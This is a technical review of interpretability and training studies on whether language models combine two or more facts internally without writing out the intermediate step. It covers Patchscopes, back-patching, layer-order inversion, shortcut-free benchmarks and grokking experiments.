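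The logit lens may have detected the bridge late. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes instead, on six LLaMA and Pythia models. One question was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they removed questions it could answer without the song title ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). This excludes many questions that the model could answer by guessing a popular name or by associating the song directly with the answer.

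When LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, Patchscopes first decoded the bridge from the end of the song title at layer 7.7 on average, and the answer from the last position at layer 16.9. Across the six models, the method found the bridge at the title in 46% to 75% of correctly answered questions. Biran and colleagues also tested whether information moved from the title to the last position, by blocking attention and by reading the vectors there. At least one of these checks detected this movement in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions.

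At the last position itself, however, the bridge became readable later than the answer, on average, in three of the six models. In LLaMA 2 13B, for example, the bridge became readable there at layer 18.2 on average. This doesn't rule out the sequential account, because the averages cover different sets of questions and the bridge had usually been readable earlier at the title. But it does suggest that "John Lennon" need not be readable at the last position before the model looks up his spouse there.

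### Bridges that arrive too late

Models often recall each fact in a chain correctly but still fail the combined question. The sequential account offers an explanation. A transformer's layers have different weights, so they may hold different facts. If the layers that can supply Lennon's spouse come before the layer where the model identifies Lennon, they have already run by the time they are needed.

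Biran and colleagues found some signs of such delays. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge became readable at layer 11.9 on average when the model failed the combined question, compared with 8.9 when it succeeded. Across the six models, the bridge appeared later on failed questions in four but slightly earlier in the other two.

They tested the explanation with a method called *back-patching*. They recorded a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. This gives information that arrived late another chance to pass through the early layers. Depending on the model and the position, back-patching corrected the model's answers to 32% to 66% of the questions it had failed despite knowing both facts.

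These figures count a question as repaired if any combination of a later and an earlier layer works. A 32-layer model has about 500 such combinations, so disturbing the model may have repaired some answers by chance. The pattern at the last position in LLaMA 2 13B is less likely to be due to chance, because back-patching worked more often when it copied the vector from upper layers into lower ones, as the explanation predicts. But Biran and colleagues did not offer a way to choose the right layers in advance, and they expect written intermediate steps to work much better in practice.

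For a more controlled test, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up entities and relations. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some also appeared in two-hop chains. It eventually learned to answer new chains if the second fact had appeared in other chains. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long training continued.

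The model formed the bridge by layer 5 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge's vector at that layer with one for the same entity, taken from a different fact. Early in training, this usually prevented the model from answering correctly. As the model got better at new chains, it answered correctly more often after the replacement, so it was learning to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it, which is evidence of reuse, the third test for an intermediate value.

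The failures came from the upper layers. When the model answered a question about a single fact, the lower layers had retrieved the answer by layer 5. The upper layers only converted it into an output, a conversion that a linear function could approximate almost perfectly. Training on single facts therefore never required the upper layers to retrieve anything. In a two-hop question, the bridge entity reached those layers, which could not retrieve the second fact.

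Zhang and colleagues repaired this in two ways. One was to train the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words, which substantially raised accuracy on the failed chains. The other was to give the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so that the upper layers could look up the same facts. The resulting model handled every kind of chain they tested. Back-patching may work for a similar reason, since it sends the bridge through the early layers again. However, large language models are trained on many facts both in chains and separately, so their failures may also have other causes.

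### Answers that appear before the bridge

If the layers handle one hop after another, longer chains should use more layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) supports this for models trained specifically on such chains. These models look up the bridge entities layer by layer, and the paper includes a proof that the number of layers must grow with the number of hops.

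Ordinary language models don't show the same pattern. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the average depth of the layers that mattered most to Llama and Qwen 3 models, and found that it did not increase for questions with more hops. As *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) notes, these scores were averaged over every token in the generated answers. Averaging could hide extra computation at the one position where the model combines the facts.

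Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge the predicted order more directly. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on two- to four-hop questions from MQuAKE, a dataset that lists the intermediate answers for each question. They focused on questions where the model answered both the whole chain and each individual fact correctly. There were 408 such questions for GPT-J, only 42 of them with four hops, and 1,214 for Llama 3.

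For each question, they used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer from which the model could name each entity in the chain, at the last token of the subject and at the last token of the question. The table gives the average layer for the first bridge at the subject and for the final answer at the end of the question, before filtering of the Patchscopes output.

| Length of chain | GPT-J: first bridge | GPT-J: final answer | Llama 3: first bridge | Llama 3: final answer |
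|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Three hops | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Four hops | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

In Llama 3, the final answer to four-hop questions became readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge. Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion*. It conflicts with a strict form of the sequential account, because attention at a given layer can only use what earlier layers have written. If the answer is present at layer 4, the model can't have derived it from a bridge that first appears at layer 5.

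Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many possibly relevant facts at once, including facts from the end of the chain, and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer from among them. Recall happens within one position, as successive layers add facts about the subject, and also across positions, as each new word of the question makes some later facts more likely. The end of a long question could then bring a plausible answer to mind before the model has identified all the bridges. They express this as a sum over possible paths π from the question x to the answer:

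P(answer | x) = Σ P(π | x) · P(answer | π, x)

Suppose a model uses the path through Texas with probability 0.7 and a direct path with probability 0.3. If the path through Texas gives "Austin" a probability of 0.9 and the direct path gives it 0.5, the total probability of "Austin" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. On this view, the order reported in earlier studies is the most likely path, but not the only one. The formula describes a transformer only loosely, because a transformer adds the contributions of all paths to the same residual stream instead of picking one.

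On this account, back-patching may work because moving a later vector to an earlier layer strengthens the early recall of facts from the end of the chain, not because it gives the model another chance to use a bridge entity it resolved too late. The success of back-patching therefore doesn't settle which account is right. Liu and colleagues found that Patchscopes could decode the later entities less often when a model knew each individual fact but failed the whole question. This fits their account, but could equally result from a failed first hop.

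### How much an early answer shows

The averages are weaker evidence against the sequential account than the name "layer-order inversion" suggests. The final answer precedes the first bridge in only one of the table's six comparisons. This does not happen in GPT-J at any number of hops, or in either model on two-hop questions, the kind that Yang and Biran studied. On three-hop questions, the final answer appears before the second bridge in both models, by 2.77 layers in Llama 3 but only 0.19 of a layer in GPT-J.

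Results for individual questions are stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues took the Llama 3 questions for which Patchscopes could decode both the first bridge and the final answer. The answer came first in 37.2% of the two-hop questions, 46.0% of the three-hop and 69.8% of the four-hop. If the order were due only to random errors that affected both entities equally, the answer would come first at most about half the time, allowing for ties, and the four-hop figure is clearly above that.

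But the errors may not affect both entities equally. Patchscopes often produces unrelated text when it reads early layers, and Liu and colleagues note that this text can include common countries and cities. If a chain ends in a well-known country, the method may name it by chance. Their measure is particularly sensitive to this because it counts a single success at an early layer, even if the next few layers produce a different answer.

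On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the average layer for the final answer is 4.24, slightly earlier than the 4.37 for the subject, although the question names the subject. These averages are especially hard to read as the order of the computation, because the model would then find the answer before identifying what the question was about.

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by discarding the 90% of Patchscopes outputs that were least similar to the question. The answer's lead over the first bridge on those questions fell from 1.37 layers to 0.17 when they applied this filter across the whole dataset, and to 0.78 when they applied it separately to each question. The inversion remains under both filters, but its size depends heavily on how the researchers clean the data.

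The second run of a Patchscope could also turn a partly processed version of the question into the answer. This could make the answer seem to appear several layers before the model would normally reach it.

Even a genuine early answer may be only a guess. Chughtai and colleagues found that, for single facts, relation words can raise the scores of likely answers whatever the subject is. A model could therefore favour a well-known capital or language before it resolves the subject. Later layers could then confirm or replace the guess once the bridges are available. The direct connection from Dallas to "Austin" in Claude may contribute such a guess, alongside the path through Texas.

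Liu and colleagues tested whether early activity near the end of the question affects the answer. They reversed causal tracing, copying one activation at a time from a run with a noisy subject into a normal run, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early activations at the last few tokens had a larger effect than those at the subject, especially on longer chains. In Llama 3, they had a much smaller effect than those at the subject. Llama 3, the only model in which the answer preceded the first bridge on average, therefore depended less on this early activity.

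For two-hop questions, the evidence favours the view that models use both a path through the bridge and direct associations, and that the importance of each varies between questions. For longer chains, the evidence doesn't support a strict rule that each hop must finish before the next begins, but it also doesn't show that models ignore the bridges. A more decisive experiment would replace the model's internal representation of the first bridge in a four-hop question, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas. If the final answer changed to match the new bridge, then an original answer that could be read early in the forward pass would have been a guess that later computation could still change.

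## Two-step tasks solved with and without the middle step

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared 18 two-step tasks of the form g(f(x)) to find out when a model computes the middle value, f(x), and when it skips it. In three of the tasks, the model must give a word's opposite in another language. Others are chained facts, in which the model is given, for example, a song, film, landmark or product and must give a fact about its artist, director, country or company. The rest use numbers, spelling and colours.

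| Task | x | f(x) | g(f(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then Spanish | hot | cold | frío |
| Artist, then birth year | Heartbreak Hotel | Elvis Presley | 1935 |
| Country, then capital | Machu Picchu | Peru | Lima |
| Add 10, then double | 7 | 17 | 34 |
| Drop the last letter, then reverse | responsible | responsibl | lbisnopser |
| Rotate the hue by 120°, then name the colour | ff0000 | 00ff00 | lime |

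Each prompt contained ten solved examples followed by a new question. The examples were bare pairs, such as a song title and a year, so the model had to infer the task from them. Earlier studies had used phrases like "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'". Khandelwal and Pavlick left out such descriptions because naming both steps might push the model towards composing. They also chose examples that shared no starting item, middle value or answer with the new question.

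### Reading the middle step layer by layer

The main analysis used a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 3 billion weights, on questions where the model got each step and the combination right. Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens at every layer to all the tokens from the start of x to the point where the answer begins. For "Heartbreak Hotel", these include "Heart", "break" and "Hotel". For each layer, they recorded the best reciprocal rank each value reached at any of these tokens. If "Elvis" came second at one token and lower at the others, its score for that layer was 1/2.

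The lens reads one token at a time, so the first token of a name or word has to represent the whole. The researchers dropped questions where two values begin with the same token, such as "modern" and the Spanish "moderno".

When the model was asked for a word's opposite in Spanish, the English opposite became readable before the model reached its answer. When it was asked for the birth year of a film's director, it could give the right year even though the director was not detectable with the lens at any layer. Most questions resembled one of these two cases, with a very strong or very weak signal for the middle value in 82% of questions. The share was between 77% and 85% in four other Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

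This split suggests that models have two ways of doing such tasks, but the scoring exaggerates the split. Reciprocal rank falls so quickly that a token ranked tenth out of the roughly 128,000 in Llama 3's vocabulary scores only 0.1. A director's name could rank far above almost every other token and still count as nearly absent.

The researchers counted either order of the steps as composition. For example, a model could get from 7 to 34 by adding 10 to get 17 and then doubling, or by doubling to get 14 and then adding 20.

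### Predicting the route from the embeddings

Why would a model compose for antonyms and not for films? Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for an explanation in the model's embeddings. A token's input embedding, e(x), is the vector that the model gives it before the first layer. Its output embedding, u(y), is the vector in the output matrix that the model uses to score that token as a prediction. For some tasks, a single vector t takes every input roughly to its answer:

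e(x) + t ≈ u(g(f(x)))

A model could do such a task by adding a fixed vector t to the residual stream, without computing a middle value. Word embeddings are well known to have some structure of this kind, in which the same shift maps many countries to their capitals.

The first step of the test is to fit t on some of a task's pairs, for which the least-squares solution is the average of the differences u(y) − e(x). The second is to add t to the embeddings of held-out items and measure how well the results match the right answers. The third is to compare the quality of that match, task by task, with the strength of the signal for the middle value.

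Suppose a task has two training items with input embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output embeddings of their answers are (2, 2) and (1, 3). The difference is (1, 2) both times, so a single shift t = (1, 2) fits both items, and a new item at (2, 1) should have its answer at (3, 3). In another task with the same inputs, the answers might be at (4, 0) and (−1, 5). The differences are then (3, 0) and (−1, 4). Their average is again (1, 2), but adding it to either input gives a point far from the answer.

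In Llama 3 3B, the direct route dominated in the tasks that a shift described well. The r², or share of the variation in the middle-value signal that the fit accounts for, was 0.65, and it ranged from 0.61 to 0.75 in the four other models. A more flexible test that allows any linear map instead of a fixed shift did somewhat worse, with an average r² of 0.53 across the five models. In Llama 3 3B, the fit for the second step alone was fairly strongly related to the route (0.51), but the fit for the first step alone had almost no relation to it (0.02).

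These correlations are based on at most 18 tasks, and the tasks are not independent. The three antonym tasks share a word list and a first step, so they provide less evidence than three independent tasks would.

Birth years are also difficult to interpret because Llama 3 splits 1946 into "194" and "6", so an analysis of first tokens covers little more than the decade. Directors of well-known films were mostly born within a few decades of each other, so a vector that maps film titles in general to the mid-twentieth century might fit quite well without any information about a particular film. Some of the apparent link between geometry and route could therefore come from answers that are already close together.

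The route is a weak predictor of whether the model gets a task right. In three of the four additional models, the strength of the middle-value signal accounted for only 8% to 14% of the variation in accuracy between tasks, though in the fourth, OLMo 2 13B, it accounted for 45%. Middle values were also readable in many questions that Llama 3 3B got wrong, so finding the director or the antonym doesn't guarantee a correct second step.

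Composition probably matters more for new combinations. A stored link from a film to its director's birth year doesn't help a model find the director's birthplace, but a model that has identified the director can look up either. Khandelwal and Pavlick also expect this but did not test it.

### Whether an unreadable value is absent

The case for direct computation depends on not finding the middle step, but the logit lens detects only what a vector holds in the format of the output vocabulary. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that middle layers don't have to use that format, because each layer can use whatever direction suits the layers after it. The paper also cites work in which the lens failed completely on two families of open models, BLOOM and OPT. Newer methods, such as the Jacobian lens, which describes a vector by its effect on the output, are meant to correct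 for this.

The lens is least reliable in early layers. This is a serious problem for two-step tasks because the middle value may appear there, as it often did in the experiments by Biran and colleagues. People may also be harder to detect than antonyms. "Cold" is a single common word, but a model could represent Steven Spielberg by his films and profession without making "Steven" a likely next token. The lens would then miss him even if the model had identified him.

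Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their analysis with a Patchscope instead of the logit lens. The results were generally similar, and tasks that had looked compositional under the lens still did. But the link with geometry was weaker. For the version of the predictor that allows any linear map, r² in Llama 3 3B was 0.52 with the logit lens and about 0.35 with the Patchscope. The agreement between the two methods strengthens the results, but both could miss the same intermediate value.

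They also made a preliminary attempt to change the middle value. Suppose the model gives the Spanish for the opposite of "hot" in one run and the German for the opposite of "big" in another. They took the vector from the point in the German run where the middle value, "small" in this example, was most readable, and inserted it into the Spanish run. If the vector carries "small" and the model goes on to translate into Spanish, the answer should change from "frío" to "pequeño".

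Across many such swaps, the score for the original answer ("frío") fell by an average of 0.95, and the score for the predicted one ("pequeño") rose by 0.20. The score for the German answer ("klein") rose by 0.24, so the inserted vector also carried either the finished German answer or an instruction to translate into German. Neither run would normally produce "pequeño", so its rise indicates that, at least some of the time, the model used a middle value from one task in the second step of another. This is evidence that middle values causally affect the model's answers and that the model can reuse them across tasks.

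Mostly, though, the swap disrupted the original answer. One reason may be that Khandelwal and Pavlick inserted every vector at layer 18 and roughly the same position in the question, which can't have been the best place for every word. The swap had smaller effects in tasks about products and companies, but it still affected questions with a readable middle value more than questions without one. This difference supports their classification, since if the lens had merely missed a middle value, the swap should have affected that question too, unless the model stores the value somewhere else. In the arithmetic tasks, the swap mainly transferred the other run's final answer.

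### Knowing both steps and failing the task

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2022 for how often a model answers both steps of a question correctly on their own but gets the full question wrong. They tested GPT-3 models with questions about celebrities, such as the calling code of a celebrity's country. Larger models answered more single-fact questions correctly, but their compositionality gap was no smaller.

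Khandelwal and Pavlick found that newer models still have a gap. The gap shrinks as models get larger in the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, but by less with each increase in size.

Small models can fail many two-step questions about famous examples even when they can answer each step separately. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between 1 and 2 billion weights on 20 chains, such as the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. The models answered nearly all the single questions correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions in the first phrasing. Their typical mistake was to give the middle value, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, so they had evidently completed the first step and then stopped.

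Sometimes the model has the operations it needs but doesn't activate them strongly enough. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined three of the tasks that Khandelwal and Pavlick used. For the task of naming the capital of the country a park is in, it identified one set of attention heads for naming countries and another for naming capitals. Across the three tasks, copying these heads' average output from successful prompts into failed ones recovered 12% to 50% of the performance. Because the average comes from many prompts, it can't supply the answer for a particular park, so the improvement more likely comes from strengthening the operations.

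In other cases, training never required the model to combine the facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" about a set of 100,000 people. For a held-out group, the models could name the friend and give that friend's birthday, but in most settings they rarely answered the combined question correctly. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) trained models similar to GPT-2 on single facts and on examples linking each middle item to itself, but not on two-step chains. These models learned the training data almost perfectly but got none of the two-step test questions right. Zhang and colleagues found that their small transformer also depended on practice at combining facts.

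### Questions without shortcuts

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without the middle step if it has learned a direct link from seeing the first and last items together. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended middle step is to find her birth year, 1984, which leads to the United States. But Johansson is American, and many texts mention her and the United States together, so a model may link the two without using her birth year. It may also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

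Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test meant to exclude both possibilities. They started with about 100,000 questions whose middle item was a country, a city, a university or a year. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and removed every question whose first item and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their known names.

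Names can also reveal the answer, as "University of Washington" does for the United States. Yang and colleagues therefore asked two other models to guess the country from the name of each university or person, and dropped the question if either succeeded. Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, passed this filter. To catch guesses based on the relation, they removed the subject from each question, as Biran and colleagues had done, and excluded the question for any model that still gave the right answer. They also excluded answers in which the model wrote out the middle item first.

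The final set has 7,232 questions. Yang and colleagues measure latent composability, the share of combined questions that a model answers correctly among those where it knows both facts. This is one minus the compositionality gap, measured on questions without known shortcuts.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two leading commercial models in 2024, did best of the 41 models in the study but scored only 8.4% and 7.6%. These totals depend heavily on the mix of questions, because the middle item is a year in 96% of them. On those questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.7% and GPT-4o 5.7%. When the middle item was a country, they scored 82.6% and 84.5%, though the set contains only 166 such questions. A typical one gives a university and asks for the national anthem of its country. The models still did well on country questions when the researchers extended the search for joint appearances to the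 whole web through Google.

Models can therefore combine two facts in one forward pass without having seen the endpoints together, but how well they do it depends on what connects the facts. Yang and colleagues suggest that models see country facts more often in training, separately or in combination. The score counts only questions where the model knew both facts, so missing knowledge was not the obstacle with years. When GPT-4o could write out intermediate steps, its overall score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%.

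Shortcuts made a large difference to scores, which averaged about three times as high on a comparable set of questions without the filters. Yang and colleagues also found that, in 85% of the celebrity questions Press and colleagues had used, the celebrity and the answer appeared together at least once in Dolma, a public training collection. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100%. The 85% figure includes every question where a shortcut was possible, even if the celebrity and the answer appeared together only once, so the share where models relied on a shortcut is probably smaller.

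Yang and colleagues also used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, an open model, and decoded the middle item more often when it was a country than when it was a year. In their results, a decodable middle item is associated with success, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick found only a weak relation between the two. This may be because the studies used different questions. Khandelwal and Pavlick chose well-known songs, films and people, which are likely to have many direct links to the answers, so a model can do well with or without the middle step. Yang and colleagues' questions exclude these shortcuts, so a model that can't compose has few other ways to succeed.

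The strictest check used OLMo 7B, whose full training text is public in its original order. For 110 two-step questions, the model had learned both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and for 12 of the 13 it had learned the single facts first. The first item and the answer never appeared together in any sequence the model was trained on.

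### Where a direct link could come from

Khandelwal and Pavlick propose that a model solves a task in a single step when training has represented the relation well, and composes steps otherwise. On this view, "film to director's birth year" could be as basic to a model as "film to director". The correlation between embedding geometry and skipping the middle step fits this idea, but it doesn't establish that the geometry causes the model to skip the step, because something else in training could produce both.

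Models may solve some two-step tasks without the middle step because the first and last items often appear together in the training text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often the subjects and objects of single facts appeared together in the training text of OLMo models and GPT-J. The average count for a relation correlated strongly with whether the model developed a good linear function for it, of the kind Hernandez and colleagues studied. Above a certain count, such functions were likely to exist even early in training. If the same is true of items two steps apart, frequent joint appearances could create both the regular geometry and the direct link. This explains the film task less clearly, since texts that mention a film probably rarely give the director's birth year.

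A model may learn a direct link between two items even if they never appeared together in training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) studied networks that had memorised a graph in which many paths lead out from one central point. The embeddings of the first and last points on a path ended up closer to each other than to those on other paths, although several links separated them. To find the start of a path from its end, a network then only needs to pick the neighbour of the centre with the closest embedding. This happened in both transformers and Mamba, a different type of network. The paper does not establish why the networks learn this arrangement instead of storing each link separately.

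If language models store facts in a similar way, removing questions whose first entity and answer appear together in the training data does not remove every way to skip the middle step. A model might connect Natalie Portman to Israel's national anthem because training placed both near other things connected with Israel, without retrieving "Israel" when it answers. To rule this out, researchers would have to replace the model's internal representation of the country and check whether the anthem in its answer changes to match.

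## Combining facts from memory and facts from the prompt

When a model answers a chained question about well-known people or places, researchers can't easily rule out that it learned a direct link between the two ends of the chain. Using invented facts removes most of this doubt. Researchers can state these facts in the prompt or train the model on them, then test whether it can combine them without writing out the intermediate step.

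### The same chains in memory and in the prompt

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared facts from memory with facts from the prompt, using the same chains of facts for both. They took 200 chains of each length from one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. One two-hop question is what year the director of *Jaws* was born. They excluded a chain if Wikidata directly linked two non-neighbouring items in it, or if one item's name contained the name of a later item.

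In the memory condition, the prompt contained only the question, and a chain counted only if the model could answer a separate question about each of its facts. In the prompt condition, the prompt stated the facts but gave every item an invented name, so the model could not rely on memory. In a third condition, the prompt stated the facts with their real names, so the model could use both sources. Prompts that stated facts also included 16 decoy chains with the same relations, and the model had to follow the right chain from its start.

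DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three large open models, answered every two-hop question correctly using facts from the prompt, but only 37% to 64% using facts from memory. At four hops, none got more than 12% right from memory, while Kimi still got 81% right from the prompt. At six hops, the models scored 2% to 6% from memory, 4% to 29% from the prompt with invented names, and 36% to 71% using both memory and the prompt.

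The last result is higher than the other two combined, but the models may not have followed all six steps. Real names have associations that invented names lack, so a model that loosely associates the first item with the last could pick the right answer from the 17 chains without following any of them. Direct associations may also have raised the memory scores, because two items with no link in Wikidata can still appear together in many texts. In that case, the models combined facts from memory even less often than their scores suggest.

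Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them. Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 models a random network of 50 to 60 points, listed as pairs of connected points. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but they could name a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Finding a point two steps away is harder than following a chain, because each point has about three neighbours and the model must rule out points it can also reach in one step.

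Smaller models can fail even on a simple chain. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers and other designs with 1.3 to 8 billion weights from scratch. One prompt gave the birth years of three people, matched three more people to them by shared birth year, and asked when one of the second group was born. Random guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers were right about half the time, and every other model stayed within five percentage points of chance. The same models were almost perfect when the prompt stated the requested birth year directly, so the difficulty was in following the link between people. These models had only been pretrained and were much smaller than DeepSeek or Kimi, and either difference could explain the gap in performance.

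Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested commercial models on chained questions without written reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, got 31% and 7%. These scores are not comparable with those from ImplicitHop, because the questions were different and the choice of questions greatly affects scores. In the shortcut-free test by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, for example, models did far better when the middle item was a country than when it was a year. ImplicitHop also leaves out chains that contain a fact the model doesn't know, which raises its scores. The difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 is easier to interpret because both answered the same questions. It suggests that some models have become considerably better at this.

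### Teaching models new facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on facts about fictional people. For example, the models learned that Russ is married to Hay, and separately that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The combined question asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also included the combined question, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The researchers kept the combined questions for the other 243 pairs as a test.

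The models learned the individual facts and usually combined them correctly when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they couldn't. In the two open models, the correct city was no more probable than answers taken from other questions.

Llama 3 8B did better when only the first fact was new. For example, it learned that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala, and then had to name that language's creator, which it had already learned in pretraining. Across 17 sets of such facts, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both facts, compared with about 65% of the questions about the second fact alone. No earlier text could have linked Hassan-Virtanen to Scala's creator, so this is good evidence that the model combined the two facts.

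The model could also combine some pairs of new facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Success with facts from the same document is weaker evidence of composition, since the model can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing from a document that mentions one and then the other. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when both facts are in the prompt, attention can reach them without the model retrieving either from the MLP layers.

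### Why a second lookup can fail

One possible cause, which Biran and colleagues tested with back-patching, is that the model identifies the bridge (Hay) only after the layers that hold the second fact have run. This problem doesn't arise for a fact in the prompt, because attention can read it at any layer.

Balesni and colleagues point out that layer order can't be the whole explanation. If each fact sat at a random depth, the two would be in the right order about half the time, and the models should have answered about half the questions correctly. They also tried to impose the right order on Llama 3 8B. They trained only the early layers on the first facts and only a group of middle layers on the second facts, then trained the whole model on combined questions. The model still did no better than chance on the test.

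*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) helps explain why the right order might not be enough. Wang, Yue and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 made-up entities and on many two-hop chains. After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly but got at most 9.2% of new chains right. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*.

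Before this improvement, the bridge (the intermediate value) was already readable in the middle of the network, but changing it had little effect on the answer. The model probably answered the training questions through direct links instead of using the bridge. During grokking, changing the bridge came to have a much larger effect on the answer, as the upper layers learned to look up the second fact from it.

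Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the difference in how much each method has to store. In one version of this experiment, the training data had 7.2 chains for every fact that could appear in them, or about 274,000 chains. Memorising all of these and the 40,000 single facts would require about 314,000 entries. A model that composes needs at most 80,000, because it stores the single facts in its lower layers and a second copy of those that serve as second hops in its upper layers. Training includes a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that stores less. Grokking came sooner when the researchers increased the penalty or added more chains per fact. Adding more entities while keeping the number of chains per fact constant made no clear difference.

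This also explains why the model couldn't use some facts in two-hop questions, even after 2 million training steps. These facts, 5% of the total, appeared in the training data only on their own, so nothing in training had required the model to make a second copy of them.

When a model has to say which of two people is older, it can look up both ages at the same depth and then compare them, so it needs only one copy of each fact. The same kind of transformer did learn to make this comparison using facts it had seen only on their own. It failed only when one lookup had to follow another, which supports the idea that the missing second copy was the problem.

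On a harder version of the comparison task, a transformer with the facts in its weights scored 99.3%, while GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the facts in the prompt, scored between 11.3% and 37.3%. Chance was 33.3%. The GPT and Gemini models were from 2024 and had to search through thousands of facts, so the result doesn't conflict with ImplicitHop, whose prompts contain only 17 short chains.

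*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) tested more directly whether a fact has to appear as a second hop in training before the model can use it as one. It removed certain facts from that position in all the training chains but left the model other ways to learn them. The model could not use those facts as second hops. The more often a fact had been a second hop in training, the sooner the model could use it in new chains.

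The small transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained also needed the second fact, but not the first, to have appeared in chains. This matches the fine-tuning results, if we assume that pretraining uses many real facts as second hops:

| First fact | Second fact | Small transformer, Zhang and colleagues | Fine-tuned models, Balesni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen only alone, or new | Seen in chains, or real | Succeeds late in training | About 20% |
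| Seen in chains, or real | Seen only alone, or new | Fails | Not tested |
| Seen only alone, or new | Seen only alone, or new | Fails | Chance |

Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one is natural, but in their experiment the natural fact always came second. If these models behave like the small transformer, they should fail when the first fact is natural and the second is new.

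The fine-tuned models may also have had too little practice at combining facts. In the group that included combined questions, Balesni and colleagues trained them on one combined question for every two single facts. That is a ratio of 0.5, far below the 7.2 in the grokking experiment.

### The form in which a fact arrives

A second copy in the right layers helps only if those layers can use the model's representation of the bridge. Balesni and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning fails at this step. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it starts from "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. To answer the combined question, it has to use the vector that results from the first fact as the input to the second, and that vector may be quite different from the input it learned to start from.

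A model's vectors for the same entity in different layers can be almost unrelated. Zhang and colleagues compared a bridge entity's vector in layer 5 with its vector in layer 1, where the model had just read the entity's name. The cosine similarity was −0.003, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. In their modified transformer, whose upper layers share their weights with the lower ones, the similarity was 0.81. This version got 97% of chains right when only the second fact had never appeared in a chain, and 84% when neither had. With facts from Wikidata written in ordinary language, the figures were 79% and 66%.

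In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested the explanation in three open language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Shi gave each model a new fact about a real person, such as a change of citizenship to Japan, and asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models had already learned most of the second facts, such as who Japan's head of state is. After ordinary fine-tuning, they could state the new citizenship but answered only about 30% of the combined questions correctly. Many of the wrong answers named the bridge itself, in this case Japan.

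After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's vector at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]" was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of questions. Replacing it with the model's vector for the new country, such as "Japan", taken from a neutral sentence, raised accuracy on one form of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The model could therefore carry out the second lookup, but fine-tuning had not given it the right input.

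Shi then added a term to the training objective that pulls this vector towards the one for reading "Japan":

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

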